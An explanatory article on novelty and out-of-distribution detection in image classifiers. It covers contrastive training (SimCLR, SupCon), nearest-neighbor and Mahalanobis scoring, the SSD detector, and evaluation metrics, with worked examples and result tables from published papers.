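# Contrastive representation learning with nearest-neighbor scoring for novelty detection

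## What is novelty detection by distance in a feature space?

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new input is of the same kind as the data a machine-learning model was trained on. The detector accepts inputs that resemble the training data and flags the rest. Its designers have no examples of the novel inputs in advance. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. An ordinary classifier can only choose among the dishes in its training set, so it labels the selfie as one of them, perhaps with high confidence. A classifier with a novelty detector can reject the selfie instead.

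One family of novelty detectors uses a neural network to turn each image into a point in a feature space, represented by a list of several hundred numbers. The detector measures how far a new image's point lies from the points of the training images. If the network places similar images close together, a large distance is a sign of novelty. Much of the research concerns contrastive learning and the k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) score. Contrastive learning trains the network by pulling chosen pairs of points together and pushing others apart. The k-NN score is the distance from the new point to its k-th nearest training point.

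Distance between raw pixels is unsuitable for detecting novelty. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that shifting an image by a single pixel can produce a large pixel-wise error, while images that hardly differ in pixels can lie far apart in a learned representation. Estimating the probability of raw images is also unreliable, because some generative models assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on.

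### The task and its names

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind a network was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, also called novel data, are inputs of a kind absent from its training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some forty detectors. A distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if nearly all of its probability mass lies in a region where the reference has almost none. The definition covers pairs of an input and its label. A car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the label "car" never occurs there, even if its photograph closely resembles the animal photographs in lighting or background. Some novel inputs are hard to detect because the detector receives only the picture, not the label.

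Several research communities study versions of this problem under different names. Yang and colleagues distinguish these versions mainly by the change the detector should flag and whether it must also classify the inputs it accepts. A *semantic shift* is a change in what the image shows, such as a new class of object. A *covariate shift* is a change in how the image looks, such as blur or a switch from photograph to sketch, while the class stays the same.

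| Name | What to flag | Must it also classify known inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Departures from a defined "normal", of either type | No |
| Novelty detection | New classes | No |
| Open-set recognition | New classes | Yes |
| OOD detection | New classes, usually | Yes |
| Outlier detection | Odd items within one fixed collection, with no separate training set | No |

Papers use these terms more loosely than the table does. Salehi and colleagues reserve "novelty detection" for the case with a single known class, and distinguish it from anomaly detection, where the training data may already contain a few abnormal items. Yang and colleagues allow many known classes in novelty detection. Zhang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as essentially one goal, and complain that the two names have led researchers to develop and compare methods separately. In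 tests, open-set papers usually split one dataset, taking perhaps six of its classes as known and four as novel, while OOD papers keep the whole dataset as known and use other datasets as novel. Scores from the two traditions are therefore not comparable, even when the method is the same.

Whether covariate shift counts as novelty depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues consider a blurry photograph of a dog to still be a dog, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Yang and colleagues agree for most classifiers but allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the model to refuse anything unlike its training images.

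### Three data settings

How much the designer can teach the network depends on the training data. In the hardest setting, the data contain only one class. A common test treats one digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the known class and the other nine as novel, and repeats this for each digit. A classifier has nothing to learn from a single class, because it can meet its training objective by giving every input the same answer. Salehi and colleagues describe this failure in Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map all the training points into a small ball. They explain that after enough training, the network maps every input, normal or abnormal, to a single point.

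In the second setting, the data contain many classes but no labels, so the network has to learn from a task built from the images themselves, such as contrastive learning. In the third, every training image has a label, so the designer can train an ordinary classifier or use the labels to choose which images to pull together in feature space. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) compared the second and third settings by computing the k-NN score on learned representations, and detection was usually better with labels.

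Some methods also train on a collection of outliers. Zhang and colleagues group these methods separately in their benchmark, and found that such outliers help mainly when the novel inputs in the test resemble them. In practice, even the other methods can use some novel examples, because the benchmark lets designers tune a detector's settings on a small set of novel images whose classes do not appear in the test.

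### From images to points on a sphere

A classifier has two stages. An *encoder*, written φ, turns the image x into a vector φ(x), its *embedding*. In ResNet-18, a small standard image network, this vector has 512 entries. A final linear layer then computes one number per class, the *logits* f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

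Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and about 2.3 when it gives 0.10. Each logit is the dot product of φ(x) with a weight vector for that class, plus a constant, so turning φ(x) towards the correct class's weight vector can raise the correct logit. Images of one class therefore tend to gather around a common direction, although the loss does not require them to form a tight group.

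The vector φ(x) that enters the final layer is called the *penultimate features*. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that nearest-neighbor distance performs poorly when computed directly on the features of a standard classifier. They first divide each vector by its length, z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, which puts every embedding on the unit sphere. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart but point the same way, so normalization maps both to (0.6, 0.8).

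On the sphere, distance and angle carry the same information. For two unit vectors a and b,

‖a − b‖² = a·a + b·b − 2 a·b = 1 + 1 − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ,

since the dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle θ between them. The distance is 0 for identical directions, √2 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. Ranking training images by smallest distance is therefore the same as ranking them by largest cosine similarity, and papers that use one or the other are often computing the same thing. Normalization does throw away the vector's length, which can carry information of its own. CSI, a contrastive method from 2020, keeps it and multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the new embedding.

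### A representation, then a score

Training the network and scoring its output are separate choices. Sun and colleagues, for example, compared the k-NN score with a score that fits a Gaussian distribution to the features, both on a network trained with cross-entropy and on one trained with a supervised contrastive loss. With this design, one can tell whether a gain comes from the embedding or the score. Any distance score also has to beat two simpler scores that use only the logits.

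The first is the *maximum softmax probability*, the highest probability the classifier gives to any class. A low value suggests novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned against reading it as confidence, because their MNIST classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The score can still work, since a detector only needs novel inputs to score lower than known ones, and most real digits score even higher than the noise.

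The *energy score* comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In its simplest form the energy is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)),

and a high energy suggests novelty. It differs from softmax in keeping the overall size of the logits. Logits of (5, 0) and (10, 5) both give a top probability of 0.993, since softmax depends only on the difference between them, but the negative energies are about 5 and 10. Liu and colleagues show the effect with a real pair, an image from CIFAR-10 (the network's training set, small photographs in ten classes) and a novel one from SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The top probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, the negative energies 11.19 and 7.11.

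They also argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, because cross-entropy training lowers the energy of known data. This argument is weaker than the example, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not the cross-entropy loss, so the loss does not determine the energy. The case for the score therefore depends on how well it does in tests.

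### Measuring a detector

A detector turns its score into a decision with a threshold. To compare scores without depending on one choice of threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, it equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, here a novel input and a known one. Suppose four known inputs lie at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 from the training data, and two novel ones at 0.5 and 0.9. The novel input at 0.9 is farther out than all four known ones, and the one at 0.5 is farther out than three, so the detector orders 7 of the 8 pairs correctly. Its AUROC is 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

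FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. With only four known inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all four, which requires a cutoff of 0.7. The detector then accepts the novel input at 0.5 and rejects the one at 0.9, so FPR95 is 50%.

FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network and tested it on Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%. Neither measure shows how well a detector works when novel inputs are rare. If 10,000 known inputs arrive with 10 novel ones, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known inputs raises 500 false alarms. Even if it catches all 10 novel inputs, only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

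FPR95 also depends on which group counts as positive. Sun and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, treat the known inputs as positive, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the novel ones as positive. Under the second convention, the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel inputs, and FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, catching both novel inputs would require lowering the cutoff to 0.5. This would also flag the known input at 0.7, one of four, so FPR95 would be 25% instead of 50%. An FPR95 from the OpenOOD benchmark therefore cannot be compared directly with one from the k-NN paper. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

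### Near and far novelty

Each of these figures depends heavily on which novel inputs the test contains. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the standard hard case is CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are different. Both datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, a larger collection, so the pictures have the same size and general look and only the objects differ. Researchers call this near-OOD. SVHN is far-OOD because its house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in both subject and low-level appearance. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift (in subject) and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift (in appearance). *MahaVar* (2026) still uses this division and includes softmax, energy and k-NN among its comparison scores.

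The line between near-OOD and far-OOD is not firm. ImageNet's thousand categories make similarity of meaning hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its novel datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" there means little more than "hard for existing detectors". *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead uses a numerical measure called confusion log probability, which is the logarithm of the average probability that an ensemble of classifiers gives to a known class when shown the novel images. Some pairs of datasets fall above its cutoff for some classes and below it for others. Far-OOD data is also not always easier to detect. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the softmax score reaches an AUROC of 88.03% on near-OOD and 90.73% on far-OOD data when CIFAR-10 is the known set, but 80.27%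 and 77.76% when CIFAR-100 is the known set.

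## How does contrastive training arrange images on the unit sphere?

A contrastive loss acts directly on the distances between the embeddings in a batch, whereas cross-entropy groups images of the same class only as a side effect. The arrangement depends largely on which pairs the designer chooses to pull together and how the loss distributes repulsion among the remaining pairs.

### One batch of SimCLR

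*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive method that needs no labels. Suppose a batch holds N = 4 photographs: two of dogs, one of a cat and one of a truck. (Real batches hold hundreds or thousands.) SimCLR first makes two altered copies, or *views*, of each photograph by cropping it at random, sometimes flipping it left to right, and distorting its colors. This gives 2N = 8 views.

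The encoder φ turns each view into an embedding, which has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18. A small network called the *projection head* turns the embedding into a shorter vector, often with 128 entries. SimCLR normalizes this vector to a point z on the unit sphere and computes the loss from these points.

Each view takes a turn as the *anchor*. The other view of the same photograph is its *positive*, and the remaining 2N − 2 = 6 views are its *negatives*. For an anchor z_i with positive z_j, the loss is

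ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(z_i·z_j / τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ].

The sum covers the seven other views, and τ is the *temperature*, a positive constant that the designer sets. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, short for normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy. SimCLR averages it over all eight anchors and trains the encoder and the head together to reduce the average.

The formula is the softmax cross-entropy of an ordinary classifier with cosine similarities in place of logits. For a given anchor, write

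q_a = exp(z_i·z_a / τ) / Σ_{b≠i} exp(z_i·z_b / τ).

Here q is the softmax probability that view a is the anchor's partner, and the NT-Xent loss is −log q for the true partner. If all seven cosines are equal, each q is 1/7 and the loss is log 7, about 1.95. In this example, the second dog counts as a negative of the first dog, just as the truck does.

### Temperature and the nearest negatives

The loss pushes harder on negatives that are more similar to the anchor. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derived the gradient of the loss with respect to each cosine. For a negative a, the derivative is q_a / τ. For the positive, it is −1/τ times the sum of the negatives' q values. The pull on the positive therefore equals the total push on the negatives, and each negative's share of the push is proportional to exp(cosine / τ).

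Suppose an anchor has three negatives at cosines 0.5, 0.1 and −0.1. At temperature τ = 0.1, the nearest negative receives 98% of the push, and the other two share the remaining 2%. At τ = 0.5, the shares are 57%, 26% and 17%. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives closest to the anchor, which researchers call *hard* negatives.

Wang and Liu also trained networks with the loss in two limits, as τ approaches zero and as it grows without bound. In the first limit, only the nearest negative matters, and only if it lies closer to the anchor than the positive does. A network trained this way learned nothing useful. In the second limit, the loss pushes all negatives away equally, and the features did markedly worse on later tasks than those from the ordinary loss. They became competitive when Wang and Liu applied the equal push only to each anchor's nearest negatives.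 This is good evidence that the focus on hard negatives accounts for much of the ordinary loss's success.

Temperature also affects how much a network learns from an easy case. Take an anchor with one positive at cosine 0.9 and one negative at cosine 0.1. The loss simplifies to

ℓ = log(1 + exp((0.1 − 0.9) / τ)).

At τ = 0.1 the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁸), about 0.0003, and at τ = 0.5 it is log(1 + e⁻¹·⁶), about 0.18. The push on the negative, q/τ, is about 0.003 at the low temperature and 0.34 at the high one. This hundredfold difference means that a low temperature nearly stops learning from this triple. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes the effect as a scaling factor, with the gradient on the anchor proportional to the total probability that the softmax gives to the negatives. Here that probability is 0.0003 at τ = 0.1 and 0.17 at τ = 0.5.

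A real anchor has many more negatives, such as 4,094 in a batch of 2,048 images. If all of these lay at cosine 0.1, the loss at τ = 0.1 would be about 0.86, because thousands of tiny terms add up. Training therefore continues at a low temperature, but it focuses on anchors that have close neighbors among their negatives.

SimCLR often should not push those close neighbors away. In a random CIFAR-10 batch, about a tenth of an anchor's negatives belong to its class, and a well-trained encoder places many of these nearby. Wang and Liu call this a dilemma between *uniformity*, an even spread of embeddings over the sphere, and *tolerance*, which they measure as the average cosine between images of the same class. When they trained on CIFAR-10, the embeddings spread almost evenly at τ = 0.07 and formed separate local groups at τ = 0.2.

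### Letting labels choose the positives

Class labels remove this conflict because they show which negatives belong to the anchor's class. In supervised contrastive learning, or SupCon, every view with the anchor's label is a positive. A dog in the batch of four photographs now has three positives (its own second view and both views of the other dog) and four negatives.

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared two ways of writing a loss with several positives. Let P be the set of an anchor's positives and n their number. The average over positives can stand outside the logarithm or inside it:

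L_out = −(1/n) Σ_{p∈P} log q_p

L_in = −log [ (1/n) Σ_{p∈P} q_p ]

Both forms reduce to NT-Xent when there is a single positive, but they behave very differently when there are more. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a ResNet-50 trained with the outside form classified 78.7% of test images correctly, compared with 67.4% for the inside form.

For example, suppose an anchor has positives at cosines 0.9 and 0.5 and one negative at 0.1, with τ = 0.1. The softmax gives the near positive a probability of 0.982, the far positive 0.018 and the negative 0.0003. Because the two positives share a total probability of at most 1, neither loss can fall below log 2, about 0.693. The inside form is already at 0.6935 because it depends only on the sum of the positives' probabilities, and the near positive alone brings that sum close to 1. The outside form is 2.02 because it takes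 the logarithm of each positive's probability separately, so the far positive adds a large penalty.

The gradients differ in the same way. Khosla and colleagues show that both forms pull the anchor towards a positive p with a weight proportional to X_p − q_p. X_p is 1/n in the outside form and the positive's share of the softmax among positives only in the inside form. In the example, the inside form gives the far positive a weight of about 0.000006, and the outside form gives it 0.48. The outside form gives the near positive a weight of −0.48, so the anchor moves away from the near positive and towards the far one until the two are balanced. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the same tendency at low temperatures, where the loss concentrates on the positive least similar to the anchor.

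*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives a matching explanation for the weaker results of the inside form. The inside form's condition is met as soon as one positive is closer to the anchor than every negative, wherever the other positives lie. Khosla and colleagues also argue that the outside form should be the better loss to minimize because it is never smaller than the inside form. This is weaker evidence than the gradients and the eleven-point gap in accuracy, since a larger loss need not train a better network.

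The papers that introduced the novelty detectors CSI and SSD (which scores contrastive features with a fitted Gaussian) both print the inside form, so anyone who rebuilds their label-based versions from the printed equation would be using the weaker loss. Later work generally uses "SupCon" to mean the outside form, as *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) does.

Accuracy improves with more positives per anchor, but the gains shrink. Khosla and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by limiting the number of positives per anchor, which otherwise averaged about 13 in a batch of 6,144 images. Accuracy was 69.3% with one positive, 76.6% with three, 78.0% with five and 78.5% with no limit. The one-positive case is equivalent to SimCLR, which doesn't use labels, so most of the benefit of labels came from the first few additional images of the same class.

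Khosla and colleagues also found a reason to normalize the head's output before computing the loss. The part of a positive's pull that points along the anchor's direction only changes the vector's length, which normalization cancels, so only the part along the sphere's surface moves the anchor. For a positive at cosine c, this part has length √(1 − c²), which is 0.44 at cosine 0.9 and 0.995 at 0.1. A distant positive can therefore move the anchor more than a close one, even before temperature has any effect.

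### Instances spread out, classes gathered

NT-Xent and SupCon favor different arrangements. NT-Xent treats every photograph as its own class, so it rewards a network for bringing the two views of each photograph together and spreading the photographs over the sphere. It does not reward placing one dog next to another. Wang and Liu illustrate this with a thought experiment in which similar images start as neighbors, and then two photographs exchange positions, together with their views. The loss stays the same, although the new arrangement may put a dog among the trucks.

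In practice, SimCLR embeddings group by subject to some extent. Wang and Liu attribute this to heavy augmentation and to the tendency of convolutional networks to abstract away detail. Once such a network has learned to ignore crops and colors, it is hard for it to separate two dogs that differ mostly in crop, color and pose. The grouping is a by-product of the augmentations and the architecture, so changing either can weaken it.

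SupCon directly rewards the network for gathering all images of a class around one direction and pushing the classes apart, so the training data form separate clusters with empty space between them. This helps novelty detection when a novel image falls in the empty space. But the loss also rewards the network for ignoring any difference between two images of the same class. In the extreme case, called *class collapse*, all of a class's training images shrink towards a single point. NT-Xent preserves more of the differences between images, but its spread-out embeddings leave less empty space in which a novel image would stand out.

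### Why training ends by discarding the projection head

Both methods compute the loss on the output of the projection head, then discard the head and keep the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the encoder's output was more than ten percentage points more accurate than one trained on the head's output. Their explanation is that the loss removes information from the head's output about whatever the augmentations change. For example, if two views of one photograph differ in color and must map to the same point, color cannot affect that point, even though it may help to distinguish a lemon from a lime.

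They tested this explanation by adding random rotations of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to the augmentations and then training small classifiers to predict the rotation. The classifiers were correct 67.6% of the time using the encoder's output and 25.6% using the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. The head had therefore removed almost all the rotation information in the encoder's output.

The benefit of the projection head does not depend entirely on what it learns. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) tested heads whose weights stayed fixed throughout SimCLR training, and all of them gave better encoders than training with no head. A fixed copy of a head from a finished SimCLR run did only about as well as a fixed random one. This suggests that part of the head's value comes from being between the encoder and the loss.

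The encoder's output is more promising than the projection head's for detecting novelty, because a novel image may differ from the training images in exactly the properties that the head removes. However, the loss directly shapes only the distances between the head's outputs. The encoder's normalized embeddings acquire the clusters or the even spread indirectly, so they are not guaranteed to have the same geometry.

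### Joining a contrastive loss to a classifier

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to use these properties for novelty detection in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argued that a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its classes apart, and may not learn others that would reveal a novel input. In their toy example, points in a plane belong to two classes that differ only in their horizontal position, and the novel points differ in their vertical position. A network trained only to classify could ignore the vertical direction, and its AUROC for the novel points was 0.67. Adding contrastive training raised the AUROC to 1.00.

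Their image network has one encoder and two heads, one for a SimCLR-style contrastive loss and one that outputs class logits for a cross-entropy loss. They train with only the contrastive loss for 1,000 passes through the data, then add the classification loss with a weight of 100 for another 100 passes on CIFAR-10 or 200 on CIFAR-100. The contrastive loss keeps images distinguishable even within a class, while the classification loss groups them by class.

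Winkens and colleagues also used *label smoothing*, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 and thereby tightens each class's cluster. To score a new image, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's training embeddings at the encoder's output and took the highest log density that any of these Gaussians gave to the new embedding. A low value suggests novelty. By keeping this score and the architecture the same while changing the training, they could attribute the differences in AUROC (in percent) to the embeddings:

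| Training | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 novel | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 novel | CIFAR-10 known, SVHN novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| With label smoothing | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| With contrastive loss | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| With both | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

Contrastive training raised AUROC by about 8 to 10 points on the two harder pairs. Label smoothing alone, which takes far less compute, raised it by about as much. In networks that already had label smoothing, the contrastive loss added 4.2 points with CIFAR-100 as the known data, 2.1 points with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and 0.3 points on SVHN. The gain specific to contrastive learning is therefore much smaller than its gain over plain cross-entropy, and it is largest where the novel images are hardest to detect.

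These were strong results at the time. Averaged over the three pairs, the full method reached 90.2%, compared with 89.1% for Outlier Exposure, which also trains on a collection of outliers. Outlier Exposure was slightly better with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, at 93.3%. The comparison with published methods is not entirely even, because Winkens and colleagues used a network three times as wide as a standard ResNet-50. At the standard width, its AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the known data fell from 78.3% to 74.2%, below the 77.5% they list for an earlier detector based on Gaussians.

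They also varied the temperature and recommended τ = 1 for detection, whereas Khosla and colleagues had found 0.1 best for classifying ImageNet with SupCon. The gain in detection was small. With CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC was 91.8% at τ = 0.1 and 92.9% at both 0.5 and 1. With CIFAR-100 against SVHN, 0.5 did better than 1. Only at τ = 0.01 did detection fall to around chance on several pairs, as one would expect when the loss depends almost entirely on the nearest negative. Because these networks also had a classification loss, the result may not carry over to purely contrastive training.

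The remaining errors were mostly on near-OOD images. A network trained on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks still accepted CIFAR-100's pickup trucks and buses as known, and often scored them as more typical of the training classes than most real CIFAR-10 test images. Contrastive training encourages an encoder to keep the features that distinguish training images from one another, but these may not include the features that separate a pickup truck from a truck.

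## How does SSD find outliers without class labels?

The detector by Winkens and colleagues uses class labels for its classification loss and to fit a Gaussian to each class. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) removes both uses by training an encoder with only the label-free NT-Xent loss and summarizing all the training embeddings with a single mean and covariance matrix. It flags a new image if its embedding is too far from that summary.

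### The algorithm

SSD first splits the known images into a training set and a calibration set. In the main experiments, it trains a ResNet-50 for 500 passes through the training set, using batches of 512 images and a temperature of 0.5. It then discards the projection head and divides each encoder embedding by its length.

Next, a procedure called k-means sorts the training embeddings into clusters. It starts from a few provisional centers, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments settle. For each cluster, SSD computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The novelty score of a new embedding z is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest cluster:

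s(z) = min over clusters of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The designer sets the threshold using the calibration images, and no step of the method uses novel images. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of accepting 95% of known inputs, the designer picks a cutoff above 950 of their scores. Using training images instead would make the cutoff too strict, because the network and the covariance matrix already fit them closely.

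Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, explain why dividing embeddings by their length matters. If a class's embeddings followed a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length, but in many image classifiers the lengths vary widely. In one such classifier, images with short embeddings received low novelty scores whether they were known or novel, so the detector accepted many novel ones. Plain black or single-color pictures often produce short embeddings, which is why a Mahalanobis detector can miss them. Normalizing the embeddings first improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models. Not all of those models used contrastive training, so the benefit is not specific to SSD.

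### Scaling distance by variance

Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data vary without correlation. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If yᵢ is the displacement of z from the mean along that direction, the two distances are

squared Euclidean distance = Σᵢ yᵢ²

squared Mahalanobis distance = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Suppose a cluster in a plane has variance 4 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second (standard deviations of 2 and 0.1). A point displaced from the mean by (3, 0) has a squared Euclidean distance of 9 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/4 = 2.25. A point displaced by (2, 0.5) has a squared Euclidean distance of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 + 0.25/0.01 = 26. The first point is therefore more unusual by Euclidean distance, but the second is far more unusual by Mahalanobis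 distance. The Mahalanobis ranking is more sensible because the first point is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, while the second is 5 standard deviations out along the narrow direction.

Across training embeddings, yᵢ² averages λᵢ, so direction i adds an average of λᵢ to the squared Euclidean distance and 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the example, the wide direction supplies 99.75% of the average squared Euclidean distance. Sehwag and colleagues argue that letting high-variance directions dominate the distance is harmful because those directions are the worst at separating novel data from known data. Known images vary widely along them, so a novel image must lie far out along them to be distinguishable.

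A test on an ordinary classifier supports the argument. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, split the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network into the nine with the highest variance and the remaining 503. The nine classified CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But the 503 were better for detecting SVHN images, which show house numbers. A Mahalanobis score from the 503 had an AUROC of 94.05%, compared with 88.09% from the nine and 93.92% from all 512. Plain Euclidean distance reached 89.33%.

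This does not hold for every network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated this kind of experiment on large pretrained image models, adding directions one by one from either end of the ordering. One model got its best results mainly from low-variance directions, but some others came close to their best with only a few high-variance directions.

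Dividing by a tiny variance can also amplify noise. A displacement of 0.001 along a direction with variance 0.00000001 adds 100 to the score, even though it may be noise. *ReMaD* (2026) therefore drops the lowest-variance directions before computing the distance. How many to drop depends on the network, since these directions carried most of the signal in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment.

### Why one cluster was enough

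SSD's k-means step turned out to be unnecessary in practice. A ResNet processes an image in four successive blocks of layers, and a detector can take its embedding from any of them. Sehwag and colleagues found that using more clusters raised AUROC on embeddings from the first three blocks but lowered it on embeddings from the last. Because the last block gave the best detection overall, they used a single cluster in all their other experiments, which made the score the distance to the overall mean.

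One cluster works better than ten on CIFAR-10, even though the dataset has ten classes, and part of the cause is probably statistical. A covariance matrix for ResNet-50's 2,048-entry embeddings has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images to estimate them from. Ten clusters leave about 5,000 images for each matrix. A hundred clusters would leave about 500, fewer than the number of dimensions, so the matrix would have no inverse. NT-Xent also doesn't directly train the network to form one group per class. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a single cluster was also best for embeddings trained with SupCon, which does group images by class. For networks trained with cross-entropy, more clusters helped.

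With a single center, scaling by variance becomes essential. For a unit vector z,

‖z − μ‖² = 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2 z·μ

SSD relies on the encoder's embeddings being spread unevenly over the sphere. If the training embeddings were spread evenly, their mean would be close to zero, and every image, known or novel, would lie at a distance of about 1 from it. Mahalanobis distance would also fail, because the variance would be 1/d in each of the d directions and every unit vector would get the same score, d. NT-Xent favors an even spread, but it acts on the projection head's output, which leaves room for the encoder's embeddings to be uneven. Known images vary a lot along some directions of the encoder's output and very little along others, and a novel image stands out when it differs from the mean along the directions where known images vary little.

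### Results against other label-free detectors

Sehwag and colleagues compared SSD with other detectors that learn from unlabeled images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a large rebuilding error suggests novelty. The rotation detector uses a network trained to predict by how much someone has rotated an image. The AUROC figures, in percent, are:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 known, SVHN novel | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 novel | CIFAR-100 known, SVHN novel | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 novel |
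|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2.5 | 51.3 | 3.0 | 51.4 |
| Deep SVDD | 14.5 | 52.1 | 16.3 | 51.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 97.9 | 81.2 | 94.4 | 50.1 |
| SSD | 99.6 | 90.6 | 94.9 | 69.6 |

An AUROC of 2.5% means that the autoencoder rated almost every house number as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images. House numbers are simple pictures and probably easy to reconstruct. Reversing the score would give 97.5%, but a designer who has never seen the novel data can't know to reverse it. SSD's lead over rotation prediction averages 7.8 points and comes mostly from the two harder dataset pairs. When CIFAR-100 is the known set and CIFAR-10 the novel one, even SSD ranks only about 70% of known-novel image pairs correctly.

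Some of the other results are less informative. SSD reached 94.8% with STL-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as novel. Sehwag and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-100's images from 32 pixels wide to STL-10's 96, which blurs them, so the detector may have responded partly to blur. On ImageNet, their results for textures conflict. The main comparison gives SSD 95.4% and a supervised network 85.1%, whereas the appendix gives SSD 85.4% and the supervised network 95.4%.

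*Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* independently tested label-free contrastive features from MoCo, which draws its negatives from a stored queue of earlier embeddings. On the standard hard pair, with CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 novel, a Mahalanobis score on MoCo features had an AUROC of 78.4%, much lower than SSD's 90.6%, even though the score used class labels. The same score reached 87.5% on a cross-entropy network. With SVHN as the novel data, MoCo did better than cross-entropy, at 90.8% against 89.1%. The training differed from SSD's in several ways, including a temperature of 0.07, 300 passes through the data and 128-dimensional embeddings. The experiment therefore does not contradict SSD's result, but it suggests that the result depends on how the network was trained.

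Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that label-free detection must fail when the training objective shares no information with the labels that define the known classes. They call this "label blindness". For example, if the known class is "red cars" and the novel class is "blue cars", augmentations that change colors at random train the network to ignore the one property that separates them. SSD works on CIFAR-10 because telling photographs apart happens to require many of the features that distinguish animals from vehicles.

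### Temperature and training length

The results by Sehwag and colleagues also show that SSD is sensitive to training. They varied the temperature using a ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 novel:

| Temperature | Classification accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| 0.1 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 |

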